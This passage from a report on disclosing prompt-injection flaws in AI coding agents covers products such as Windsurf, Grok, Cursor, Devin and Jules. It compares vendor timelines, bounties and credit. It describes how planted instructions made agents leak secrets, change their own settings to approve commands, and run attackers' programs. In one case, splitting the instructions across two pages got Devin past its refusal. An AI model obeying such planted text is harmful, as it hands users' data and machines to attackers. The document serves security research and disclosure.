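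HiddenLayer showed that instructions hidden in a project's introductory file could make Windsurf collect secret keys and send them out, even when the user had turned off automatic execution of commands. According to *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025), HiddenLayer emailed the vendor on 1 August and followed up on 14 August. It had received no reply by 18 September and published on 17 October, 77 days after the first email.

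Windsurf was answering Tenable during the same weeks, so HiddenLayer's email may simply have been lost. Windsurf preferred reports through HackerOne, but HiddenLayer doesn't mention trying that or any other second channel. Tenable also gave dated notice, which HiddenLayer doesn't record doing. Both firms then published the full text of their attacks while Windsurf was still vulnerable. This was apparently unnecessary, since developers can avoid opening untrusted projects in Windsurf without seeing a working example.

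VerSprite reported a flaw in CodeGPT, an AI extension for a popular code editor, on 21 August 2025. It was another case of the image leak, set off by instructions hidden in a code file. In *Another Day, Another Leak*, VerSprite says it emailed the report and also contacted several administrators of CodeGPT's server on Discord, a chat service, but nobody acknowledged it. When a new version appeared six days later, VerSprite tested it in case CodeGPT had fixed the flaw silently, but the flaw remained. VerSprite advised users to keep sensitive projects away from such extensions. This account comes only from VerSprite, as is usual when a vendor never replies.

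A vendor may acknowledge a report and then stop replying, as xAI did in 2026 after a report of an exploit in Grok. Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, found that a web page could carry encrypted instructions past Grok's filters. When a user asked only for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's chat history to the attacker. According to Adversa's account in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* (2026), the company told xAI on 3 June, directly and through HackerOne, and xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix. Adversa raised it again on 4 and 10 August, and Cyber Security News (2026) reports that xAI did not reply to either message.

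Adversa reproduced the attack on 19 August and published the next day, 78 days after reporting it. *Grok chat history leak* (2026) withheld the working text but explained the method in enough detail that a skilled attacker could probably rebuild it. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared. Adversa waited two months after its report before its first recorded follow-up, which is hard to defend for a flaw that exposed private chats. Asking in mid-June would have taken little effort and might have allowed an earlier warning.

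### Why Rehberger did not wait on Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with AI agents, in November 2025, and about a week later Rehberger described five security weaknesses in it. A week is far too short under any policy discussed so far, but the usual reason for waiting, to avoid giving attackers new information, mostly did not apply.

Google built Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Rehberger reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and wrote about them in his public series that August. Several remained in Google's product, including data leaks through images and through a tool that opens web addresses. Anyone who had read the earlier posts could try the same attacks on Antigravity. Other researchers were already reporting similar problems, and Google had begun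 to list them on a public page of known issues, where it said it was working on fixes.

Google had therefore not ignored Rehberger, who guessed that Antigravity's release had caught the company's security team somewhat off guard. He left out the text of his attacks and advised users to turn off automatic commands and disable dangerous tools. He also withheld other, previously undiscussed flaws until Google fixed them, declined to fix them or ran out of time.

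This seems a sensible way to split a report, though the old material still carried some risk. Rehberger confirmed that he could make Antigravity download and run an attacker's program, so attackers could tell that a product with many new users was worth the effort. But those users had little reason to look up earlier problems in Windsurf, and a warning was most useful that week, while they were choosing their settings.

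### Vendors' reasons for silence

Vendors and researchers now most often attribute silence to the volume of reports. GitHub tightened the rules of its bounty programme in 2026 after a surge in poor reports, partly written with AI tools, according to a summary on daily.dev. Mindgard wondered whether overload explained Cursor's silence, but Cursor didn't give that as a reason, and the evidence for it is thin. HackerOne's staff had already reproduced the flaw and delivered the details by 20 January, so Cursor did not have to pick the report out from many others. Cursor also published an advisory on 13 February for a different Git-related flaw, reported by another firm.

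A later report to Cursor is a better test. Manifold found that Cursor's command-line agent could run commands from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the project. According to Manifold's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* (2026), it reported this through HackerOne on 20 July, and Cursor shipped a fix three days later. Cursor then closed the report as "Informative" and published no advisory. Evidently, Cursor could fix a flaw quickly even when it denied that the flaw existed. But this was the week after Mindgard's article, when Cursor had more reason than usual to be careful, so it may not have responded as quickly in the spring.

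Mindgard also suggested that Cursor was distracted by its sale to SpaceX. The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* dates the sale to June, by which time Cursor had already left four requests unanswered. Negotiations could have started earlier, but there is no evidence that they affected the security team. The failed automation accounts for only the first month.

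The explanation that best fits Cursor's behaviour is that it considered the flaw out of scope. In June, the security firm Cymulate had described the same class of flaw in several coding tools. Cursor closed Cymulate's report within eight days, saying such findings "lack an attack vector", according to The Hacker News. Other companies hold similar views. OpenAI rejected Cymulate's report on its Codex app, and GitHub tells researchers that a user who clones a repository has chosen to trust its code. A company can reasonably limit what it pays for this way, but that is a poor reason to leave a flaw in place, and CERT/CC advises vendors to fix out-of-scope flaws whenever they can. Scope also doesn't explain silence, because a vendor that has rejected a report can still send the researcher a short reply saying so.

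Difficulty is a more plausible excuse for prompt injection than for git.exe, which had a well-known remedy. Windsurf told Tenable that it was still thinking through a solution, and no vendor can remove the underlying weakness from a language model. But Tenable had proposed a specific change, and Windsurf could have said whether it was feasible. Even a busy vendor can usually send a first reply. HackerOne sets its programmes a baseline of three business days for a reply from a human.

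## The Month of AI Bugs and other public series

A researcher with several unanswered reports can publish them together as a series. Rehberger did this in August 2025 with 29 posts, nearly one a day, mostly about prompt injection in coding agents. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) lists his aims as warning users, holding unresponsive vendors to account, and getting vendors to triage and fix flaws faster.

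The format was old in security research. In July 2006, H. D. Moore published a web browser flaw every day as the Month of Browser Bugs, and other researchers then held similar months for other kinds of software. Rehberger notified vendors privately before publishing, at least a month or so ahead in every case where the date of his report is known.

### Outcomes by product

The table follows the numbering in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, which lists all the posts. The first fifteen appeared daily from 1 to 15 August, and the later day counts assume that the posts continued at one a day. Dates are in 2025 unless marked otherwise.

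| Product and post numbers | Private report | Vendor's answer | Days to publication | Status at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (1) | October 2024 | No reply to recent questions about the fix | 274 to 304 | Unfixed |
| Codex, from OpenAI (2) | 10 June | Closed as "Not Applicable" the same day | 53 | Unfixed |
| Cursor (4) | 30 June | Resolved 7 July, released 29 July | 35 | Fixed |
| Amp, from Sourcegraph (5) | Early July | Fixed within days | About 30 | Fixed |
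| Amp (16, 17) | 14 June | Fixed quickly | 63 and 64 | Fixed |
| Devin, from Cognition (6, 7, 8) | 6 April | Confirmed receipt, then silence | 122 to 124 | Unfixed |
| Claude Code, from Anthropic (11) | Unknown | Fixed quickly | Unknown | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot (12) | Unknown | Patched in August | Unknown | Fixed |
| Jules, from Google: hidden text (15) | 26 May | Asked to see the draft, gave no status | 81 | Unfixed |
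| Amazon Q (18) | Unknown | Fixed 29 July | Unknown | Fixed |
| Amazon Q (19) | 4 July | Fixed 17 July, asked for a delay | 46 | Fixed |
| Amazon Q (20) | 5 July | Resolved 8 August | 46 | Fixed |
| Kiro, from Amazon (26) | 15 July | New version by 5 August | 42 | Partly fixed |
| Cline (27) | 29 May | No triage | 90 | Unfixed |
| Windsurf (21, 22, 23, 28) | May | Unknown | 82 or more | Unknown |
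| OpenHands (9, 10) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jules: data leaks and remote control (13, 14) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Filesystem server (3), deep research agents (24), Manus (25) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Nine posts covered flaws that the vendor had fixed, one covered a partial fix, and seven covered flaws that were still open. The status of another eleven is unknown. The last post demonstrated AgentHopper, an experimental AI virus, so it has no fix status. Several posts shared a report. Counted by report, eight were fixed, one was partly fixed and five were unfixed. Rehberger chose which products to test and which findings to publish, so these figures are not a fix rate for the industry.

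In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger gives only August as the date of Microsoft's Copilot patch, so the patch may have come out slightly after his post of 12 August. At least one Windsurf flaw listed as unknown was probably still open in September, when Tenable (2025) was still asking for an approval step on the tool that opens web addresses. Embrace The Red later described the same leak in Antigravity.

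The third is Kiro, a code editor that Rehberger tested on the day Amazon Web Services (AWS) released it. It could change its own settings without asking, so planted text could make it approve any command. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports the flaw as fixed. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) says the new version asks for confirmation in "Supervised" mode, but mentions no new confirmation in "Autopilot" mode, which the flaw had also affected.

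Most of the repairs before publication were small. Cursor could draw diagrams containing images from outside addresses, which let an attacker send data out. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* says Cursor resolved this within a week, though users waited another 22 days for the release. Amp, like Kiro, could edit its own settings, and Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* says Sourcegraph fixed this within days. Anthropic removed four networking commands from the list Claude Code could run without asking, according to a summary on daily.dev.

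AWS also fixed its flaws fairly quickly, but disagreed with Rehberger about how serious they were. Amazon Q treated a file-search command as harmless, although the command can start any other program. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* says AWS quietly fixed this after 13 days and asked him to hold his post for four weeks so they could coordinate. AWS then told him that the attack "first requires system compromise". In his demonstration, the user only had to ask Amazon Q to explain a file that had instructions planted in a comment.

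AWS's bulletin describes the attack differently, as requiring an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file. The two descriptions are compatible, since a developer can open a file on purpose without knowing what is in it. But programmers download other people's code all the time, so "system compromise" is a poor description of doing that.

### Devin: one report and three posts

Devin is a coding agent that works on its own machine in Cognition's cloud, with a browser, a command line and, by default, unrestricted internet access. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's use. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how he planted text that led Devin to download and run his program, which gave him control of the machine. When the program failed to run at first, Devin changed the file's permissions and tried again.

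His timeline, with two common deadlines added for comparison, is as follows:

- On 6 April 2025, he reported the flaws to Cognition with six recommendations.
- A few days later, Cognition acknowledged the report.
- On 21 May, CERT/CC's 45-day period would have ended.
- On 5 July, a 90-day deadline would have expired.
- On 6 August, after 122 days, he published the first post. The other two followed on 7 and 8 August.

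Rehberger asked Cognition when it would fix the flaws, how the work was going and whether they could coordinate publication, but got no answer. This is his account alone, and he doesn't say when he asked, or whether he tried a second channel or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

Cognition's current policy asks researchers to stay silent until a fix, so Rehberger would have had no set date for warning anyone. Customers could act on a warning by limiting the code, passwords and network access they put on Devin's machine, since an attacker who takes over the machine gets all of it. Rehberger advised keeping sensitive data and important infrastructure away from Devin.

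The second and third posts added detail from the same report. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* showed data leaving through the command line, the browser and images. A fourth route, through Slack link previews, failed. Slack can fetch a preview of a link as soon as someone posts it, which would have sent the data out automatically. But Cognition had apparently turned previews off for Devin's messages, so it had already considered at least one leak of this kind.

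Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* covered a tool that could open Devin's machine to the public internet. Devin refused the planted instructions at first, then complied when Rehberger split them between two web pages. This supports his main recommendation that Cognition should ask the user to approve sensitive actions outside the chat, where approval doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

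### Would fixing the flaws have spoiled the products?

Halfway through the month, Willison (2025) suggested in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had mostly left a flaw open when fixing it would make the tool much less useful, and that some of these tools were "simply insecure as designed".

One way to test this is to check what each missing fix would have required and whether a comparable product already had it.

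| Unfixed report | Possible repair | Likely cost to users | Where it already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: leak through images | Stop trusting domains where anyone can rent storage | Some images don't load | Bing Chat, since 2023 |
| Codex: preset list of trusted sites | Replace a broad domain with exact addresses | Some downloads need separate permission | Codex's own custom setting |
| Devin: remote control and leaks | Block outside connections by default, ask before risky actions | Much less unattended work | Codex, where internet access was off by default |
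| Jules: hidden text | Remove the invisible characters | Almost none | Amp |
| Cline: leak through images | Ask before loading images from unknown sites | An occasional click | GitHub Copilot Chat, which stopped showing such images |

Only Devin really fits Willison's explanation. An agent designed to work unattended is much less useful if it has to keep asking for approval. Even so, Cognition could have stopped data from leaking through images, or warned customers about passwords, without changing how Devin works.

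The ChatGPT and Codex flaws had almost the same cause. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* showed that the check OpenAI introduced in 2023 accepted any address on a Microsoft domain where customers can rent storage and read its access logs. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* showed that an attacker could rent a server on one of 71 preset domains and control Codex from it. Tightening either list of allowed domains would have taken modest effort, although OpenAI would have had to look for other domains with the same problem.

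The Jules flaw is the clearest counterexample. Jules followed instructions written in invisible characters because its underlying Gemini model did. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger reported Gemini's behaviour on 22 February 2024 and Google accepted it as a valid bug, but it was still there 540 days later. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph quickly fixed the same problem in Amp, apparently just by cleaning the input. Rehberger says OpenAI removes these characters before they reach its models. Google could have fixed the problem in either Gemini or Jules, and each team may have expected the other to do it.

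Embrace The Red's *Cline* says that Rehberger reported to Cline through its dedicated security page and heard nothing for 35 days. He then opened a public ticket complaining that nobody was looking at security reports. Someone closed the ticket the same day, but no triage followed.

Willison's reading fits the evidence better if one counts posts, since three of the seven unfixed ones concern Devin. The posts with unknown status might also support it, because OpenHands and Jules are similarly independent agents. He was writing on 15 August, when six of the ten posts with a known status described unfixed flaws, compared with one in seven of the later ones. But over the full month, a better predictor of a fix was whether someone at the vendor had taken up the report as a security problem.

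### What the vendors did afterwards

The clearest change came from AWS. In August it told Rehberger that it would not issue a public advisory about the hidden-text flaw in Amazon Q, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. It published one on 7 October. The advisory opens by referring to his blog posts, lists the versions that contain the fixes, and thanks him, HiddenLayer and the researcher Ari Marzouk. His series very probably prompted the advisory, but its publication can't have prompted the fixes, which AWS had finished by 8 August.

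In July, an intruder got a malicious prompt into an official release of the Amazon Q extension, and the press reported it on 23 July, according to a reconstruction in mbgsec's *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), on Michael Bargury's blog. The incident may have hurried AWS's two later fixes, but it can't explain the file-search fix of 17 July, which came before AWS removed the prompt.

Similar flaws reappeared in both Amazon Q and Kiro. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes a 2026 flaw in Amazon Q, which automatically loaded connections to outside tools from a project's files, so opening a malicious project could run an attacker's code. AWS fixed the flaw and told Kovacs of SecurityWeek that customers who block automatic updates should upgrade. In July, Intezer (2026) showed that a malicious tool configuration could again make Kiro run code without the user's approval. On Kiro's release day, Rehberger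 had reported an attack through the same kind of configuration.

Cline kept ignoring reports even after Rehberger's post about an unanswered one. On 27 August, the day that post was due, Mindgard reported four more flaws, three of which it considered critical. Mindgard writes in *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025) that it sent three emails in September and October and got no reply. On 28 October it asked publicly on LinkedIn for a contact, and Cline's vice president of engineering replied the next day.

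When Mindgard tested the current version of Cline on 31 October, its attacks no longer worked. Two failed because the model detected the planted instructions and did not follow them, so different wording might still work. Mindgard did not test many variants, and Cline never told it what had changed. Early in 2026, Khan's *Clinejection* showed that text in a public ticket could compromise Cline's official releases through an AI system that sorted incoming tickets. Cline has since removed that system.

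Windsurf's record was no better. HiddenLayer (2025) got no reply to its own report, even after Rehberger's four posts in August. Another flaw became public in April 2026. According to PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)*, malicious web content could change Windsurf's tool settings and run a program without any action by the user.

Vendors that had responded well to one report did not always do so with later ones. Cursor resolved Rehberger's report in a week, but gave Mindgard no updates for months in 2026. After the series, Rehberger found that planted text could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic first called this a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability, and later accepted that such leaks were in scope.

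### AgentFlayer: six products at one conference

Zenity, Bargury's company, presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August 2025. Most needed no click from the victim. For example, an attacker who knew a ChatGPT user's email address could take over the assistant and search the user's Google Drive for secret keys.

Bargury's post gives the status of each report:

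| Product | Status at publication |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fixed |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Fixed |
| Cursor, connected to the ticket system Jira | Closed, "known issue" |
| Salesforce Einstein | Closed after more than 90 days, fix in progress |
| Google Gemini | Closed after more than 90 days |
| Microsoft Copilot | Same status as Gemini |

Bargury explains that "fixed" here means only that the particular injection no longer works, so a different wording might still succeed. The fixes in these two entries are therefore weaker than, for example, Cursor's fix to its diagrams, which closed a route for data to leave.

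"Closed" is ambiguous as well. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the flaw and were working on it, that "Salesforce Security does not provide timelines for the fix", and that it was closing the case. Salesforce had accepted the finding, but Zenity had no one to ask about the fix and no date to expect it. The attack could redirect a company's correspondence with its customers through an attacker's mail server. Cursor replied that outside tool connections were a known risk, and advised users to review each one and connect only to trusted content. That advice is hard to follow with Jira because a company's own system can turn an outsider's email to a support address into a ticket, as it did in Zenity's attack.

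When researchers disclose a flaw at a conference, the publication date depends on the event's schedule, not on the flaw. Zenity's timing was defensible in the cases of Salesforce and Google, which had more than 90 days' notice. The Black Hat slot also gave Zenity a large audience of possible customers.

### IDEsaster and the batches of 2026

In December 2025, Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and assistants under the name IDEsaster. According to The Hacker News, he had found them over six months, and 24 had CVEs. He was most surprised that several of his general attacks affected every AI code editor he tested.

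Unlike the flaws in Rehberger's month, many of the flaws in Marzouk's batch shared one cause. Code editors have long had features that are safe when a person uses them, such as fetching a file from the web to check the format of another. An AI agent can trigger the same features when planted text tells it to. If the agent writes private data into the address of the file, the editor sends that data out when it tries to fetch the file. The vendors inherited these features from the editors they built on, and Marzouk thinks they overlooked the features when they considered what an attacker could do.

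The vendors handled this leak differently. Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains Junie have CVEs for it, GitHub Copilot and Kiro do not, and Claude Code's maker addressed it with a security warning. Comparing products by their CVEs is therefore misleading, since a product without one may have had the same flaw.

Later batches have mostly come from security firms. OX Security published a set in April 2026 that included the Windsurf flaw. PolicyLayer's summary traces the set to one design decision in Anthropic's software for MCP, a standard that connects AI assistants to outside tools. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* groups its findings from several vendors into two classes: tools that run a planted program because they look in the project folder first, and tools whose settings an attacker can rewrite. Grouping findings by cause lets developers whose products aren't listed check for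 the same mistake.

Researchers can also publish an attack pattern without naming the affected products. In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks on three agent platforms that it said it could not name. All three attacks abused commands that the agent could run without approval, a flaw that Amazon Q also had. Developers can learn nearly as much from this kind of report as from one that names the products, but users can't tell whether they are affected, and no vendor has to explain itself.

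### What a series adds and what it risks

A series is most useful for comparing how vendors respond. When a vendor leaves a flaw open, outsiders usually can't tell whether it was hard to fix. Rehberger tested many products for the same few flaws within months of each other, so readers could see that Sourcegraph had quickly fixed what Google had left open for a year and a half. A single report on Jules would have made Google's delay look more like a technical problem.

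A researcher who works across products can also find flaws that involve more than one vendor. In his talk for Ethiack, Rehberger described how GitHub Copilot and Claude Code could change each other's settings to remove restrictions. He found it hard to get this fixed because each vendor typically looks only at its own agent.

Batches also provide some evidence that different researchers find the same flaws, which matters for how long embargoes should last. Willison noted that Elad Beber independently reported the flaw in Anthropic's Filesystem server that Rehberger described. The CVE for Rehberger's Copilot attack also appears among Marzouk's findings, and AWS thanked three separate parties for the flaws in Amazon Q and Kiro. These researchers were all looking at the same popular tools, and criminals have the same reasons to look at them.

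Rehberger published seven posts in four weeks about flaws that had not been fixed. An attacker could read them as a list of targets, while a company using several of the products had to work through a new warning almost every day. He withheld the working exploit text for ChatGPT and Cline, but printed it in full for Codex and Jules and showed it in screenshots for Devin. The Codex decision is the easiest to defend, because OpenAI had rejected the report. For Jules and Devin, he could have given the same warning without publishing the text.

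A calendar is also a bad way to choose publication dates. Devin's users got their warning 32 days after a 90-day deadline would have expired, while Google had only 81 days between the Jules report and publication. Some flaws stayed unpublished even after vendors had fixed them. Rehberger's post came 33 days after AWS released its file-search fix, partly because AWS had asked for a delay, and until then customers who had not updated had no public notice that they should. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* came out nine weeks after the flaw was reported, although Sourcegraph had handled the report quickly.

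Publicity also affects which flaws get attention, since a dramatic demonstration on a famous product makes a better post than a dull one on a tool with more at stake. The need to fill a month may be why one report on Devin became three posts and Windsurf got four, which makes both products look worse to readers who count posts instead of reports. Rehberger promoted the series with its own website and made videos for many of the posts, but he also paid for the Devin test himself and praised vendors that responded well. Zenity and the other firms had products to sell. These incentives don't make a finding false, and most of these attacks can be checked by running them.

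A researcher planning a series could avoid most of these problems by giving each report its own deadline and publishing when it expires, or soon after the fix. The comparison can follow later in a single article, with one row per report and the date of the last test. That article should leave out working injection text for any unfixed flaw. This approach would get less attention than a post a day. The attention in August 2025 did prompt AWS's bulletin, but the bulletin covered flaws AWS had already fixed, so a series limited to fixed flaws could have prompted it just as well.

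## How vendors acknowledge, pay and credit researchers

A researcher may get five things from a vendor: confirmation that the finding is valid, a fix, a payment, public credit and permission to publish. AWS, for example, publicly credited Rehberger in its October 2025 bulletin. Vendors often provide these things separately or not at all, partly because different people decide on them. At Google, for example, a panel decides on rewards, while the product team decides what to fix.

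### Three payments for one kind of attack

In October 2025 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, reported a prompt injection in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes on GitHub for security flaws. He put his instructions in plain view in the title of a proposed change, and the tool carried them out and posted the results, which could include secret keys, as a comment. He and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then made similar attacks work on Google's Gemini CLI Action and on Copilot Agent, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. He published the findings in April 2026.

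All three companies paid him, as Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported:

- Anthropic asked whether the attack could reach more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100.
- Google paid $1,337.
- GitHub first called the flaw a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March.

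The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan's own post, which ThreatCluster reproduces, also puts the payment at $1,337.

None of the companies published an advisory, assigned a CVE or replied to Lyons's questions. Anthropic added a warning to the tool's documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. GitHub classed the flaw as a known architectural limitation and told the researchers that their work had "sparked some great internal discussions", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Neither article gives a reason from Google for not publishing an advisory or assigning a CVE.

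Anthropic paid Guan only $100 for a flaw rated 9.4, probably because of its bounty terms. The May 2026 version offers a discretionary $100 for reports that lead to a warning in the documentation, and it ranks flaws in tools of this type below flaws in core products. Anthropic may have written these rules after it paid Guan, but the sum matches. Under such a rule, a researcher's pay depends on which remedy the vendor chooses, and a warning costs the vendor less than a repair.

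The warning also leaves the work to users. It is awkward for a security reviewer, because changes proposed by strangers most need review. But users can follow the documentation's suggestion to have a maintainer approve outside contributions before the tool runs.

Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked one command and Google had added protective wording to Gemini's instructions. He thought both tools still had more access than they needed, though he hadn't tried to fully bypass Anthropic's change. SecurityWeek mentions no change by GitHub, so GitHub may have paid its $500 without fixing the problem.

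Of the three vendors, only Google is known to have credited the researchers by name, listing Guan, Neil Fendley, Zhengyu Liu, Senapati Diwangkara and Yinzhi Cao. SecurityWeek instead names Guan, Liu and Gavin Zhong. The lists may cover different parts of the work, but the mismatch is a good reason for vendors to ask whoever reports a flaw whom to credit.

### Fixes without acceptance, and acceptance without a fix

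A vendor can fix a reported flaw while denying that it affects security. After a Manifold report in July 2026, Cursor took three days to stop its command-line agent from running a project's commands before the trust prompt. It then closed the report as "Informative", the label for findings without security impact.

According to Manifold, Cursor objected that the user had to download or open a malicious project and that Manifold had not demonstrated a way around the trust check (Mascellino, 2026, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*). Manifold replied that downloading projects is what the product is for. In 2025 Cursor had accepted a similar flaw, rated 8.8, that required the same step.

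Cursor's other reason is hard to reconcile with its fix, which moved the command behind the trust prompt. Perhaps Cursor counts only attacks that defeat the prompt once it has appeared. This distinction makes no difference to the user, because the attacker's command has already run. Cursor left the fix out of its July changelog, and according to Manifold, the command still ran outside the agent's sandbox in August.

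The "Informative" label may also have affected Manifold's right to publish. Under HackerOne's default setting, a report closed as "Resolved" becomes public within 30 days of a request if neither side objects, but an "Informative" report needs the vendor's agreement. A vendor that labels a fixed flaw "Informative" can therefore withhold credit and block the normal route to publication. Manifold published on 10 August, 12 days after Cursor closed the report.

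Justin O'Leary had the opposite experience with Google, which accepted his finding and then neither fixed it nor paid. It was a flaw in cloud software, not in an AI assistant, but the same confusion could arise with an injection report. Config Connector, a Google tool for managing cloud resources, could let someone with limited access take control of a whole organisation's account. Lyons (2026), in *Google told researcher 'Nice catch!' Then denied bug bounty*, gives these dates:

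- On 8 March 2026, O'Leary reported the flaw.
- On 27 March, a Google engineer accepted the report, wrote "Nice catch!" and told him to check his payment settings.
- On 7 April, an automated message told him that the reward panel had refused payment and that the software was working as intended.
- On 18 June, when the article appeared, Google's system still listed the report as accepted and high priority, and there was no fix.

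Google told Lyons that the attack works only if a customer has given administrator powers over the organisation to Config Connector's account. Varonis' *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2026) finds this technically accurate, but adds that Google's documentation doesn't make the danger obvious. A fix would be difficult because Google would have to check each user's own cloud permissions, and the tool exists so that users don't need any.

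Google's final decision is therefore defensible, but it communicated poorly. The engineer could have written that the attack worked and that the product team would judge whether the behaviour was intended. O'Leary would then have known that Google had reproduced his finding but not yet accepted it, and would not have expected money.

O'Leary also told Lyons that Microsoft had rejected his report of a flaw in its Azure Backup service and then patched it without an advisory. If so, he got only a fix. In February 2026, Mindgard told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that a user who approves a project folder once also approves every later change to its files. Mindgard got none of the five things. According to its *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, all three companies closed the report because they considered the behaviour intended or of no security consequence. Mindgard published its findings anyway.

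### How duplicates decide credit

When two people report the same flaw, the vendor usually rewards whoever reported it first. Anthropic pays only for the first report it can fully reproduce, and HackerOne reserves public recognition for the first person to file. The rule encourages researchers to report quickly and stops them from collecting extra bounties by having friends report the same flaw. But researchers can't see one another's private reports, so they have to trust the vendor about who came first.

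Manifold ran into this rule repeatedly with GitSpawn, the set of eight flaws it published on 1 September 2026. Git can read a command from a project's own settings and run it. Many coding agents start Git as soon as they open a folder, so a malicious folder could run an attacker's command without any language model being involved. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, and The Hacker News describe what happened to each report:

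| Product | Vendor's answer to Manifold | Fixed by 1 September | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| goose | Acknowledged | Yes | Advisory that credits Manifold's researcher |
| Codex | Apparently a duplicate | Yes | Three CVEs that credit three other groups |
| Cursor | Duplicate | Yes | No advisory found |
| Claude Code, on opening a folder | Duplicate of a report made the same day | Yes | No mention found in the changelog |
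| Claude Code, cloud review feature | Duplicate of an internal ticket | No | None found |
| Grok Build | Duplicate of a report closed as "Informative" | No | None found |
| Qwen Code | Accepted | No | None found |
| Hermes Agent | No triage after six contacts | No | A CVE, despite the lack of triage |

paddo counts five duplicates but gives the vendor's answer for only four. Codex must be the fifth, since the vendors of the remaining three products either accepted the report or never assessed it.

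Manifold and another researcher reported the Claude Code flaw on the same day, 26 June, and a few hours may have decided who got the bounty. Anthropic's own staff had already logged the flaw Manifold reported in the cloud review feature. An internal ticket shows only that someone at the company knew about a flaw, so this case doesn't support paddo's reading of all five duplicates as proof that other researchers had found the same holes.

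Google reserves the status "Duplicate" for flaws that an outside researcher has already reported, and closes a report under a different status if its own staff found the flaw first. Other vendors should copy this distinction, because a researcher who learns that another outsider found the same flaw has more reason to press for a faster fix than one who learns only that the vendor has not finished fixing it.

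xAI's handling of the Grok flaw is the least defensible. It had closed the earlier report, from 1 July, as having no security impact, then rejected Manifold's report as a duplicate of it. Nobody had earned credit for the flaw, and Grok Build still ran the attacker's command on 1 September. A vendor should reconsider its rejection of a report before treating a later one as a duplicate.

Whether a vendor counts a problem as one flaw or several also affects how many people it credits. OpenAI issued a separate CVE for each of three Git settings, so three groups got their names on a public record. Under Anthropic's terms, several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty. That is reasonable for money, since one repair may fix them all, but credit costs the vendor almost nothing. AWS thanked three parties for the flaws in Amazon Q, and any vendor could thank everyone who reported a flaw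 before the fix.

Researchers can sometimes check a vendor's claims about their reports afterwards. In *justafewbugs*, Li-Yates (2026) describes 95 reports to Google's bounty programme for Android and its own devices, which earned $250 in total. Li-Yates compared the relevant functions in Google's released software with the closed reports and found eight fixes for flaws that Google had called duplicates or not vulnerabilities. Google had neither paid nor credited Li-Yates for any of them.

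This is one researcher's account. A later repair doesn't prove that the vendor was wrong to label a report a duplicate, because the vendor may have been fixing the flaw in response to an earlier report. The repairs are harder to explain where Google had denied there was a vulnerability. Outsiders can't make this comparison for an assistant that runs on the vendor's servers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask in return

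OpenAI's policy on assigning CVEs (OpenAI, 2025) and Anthropic's bounty terms of May 2026 have similar rules on credit but differ on when a researcher may speak publicly.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming receipt | Aims for 3 business days | 3 business days |
| Credit | On request, in an advisory, release notes or list of CVEs | With the researcher's permission, in anything Anthropic publishes |
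| Payment | Possible for reports made through the bounty programme | First reproducible report only |
| Publishing before a fix | Asks the researcher not to | Forbidden without written confirmation, even to say that a flaw exists |
| Publishing after a fix | Agrees on a timeline with the researcher | Still requires written confirmation |
| Deadline for the company to allow publication | None stated | None stated |

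Both companies promise to credit researchers in their advisories or release notes, so a researcher whose finding never leads to one may get no credit. OpenAI also has a hall of fame on Bugcrowd, which its contact file links to. Google's list of the five people behind the Gemini finding didn't depend on an advisory either. Such lists benefit researchers, but names alone don't tell users what was wrong.

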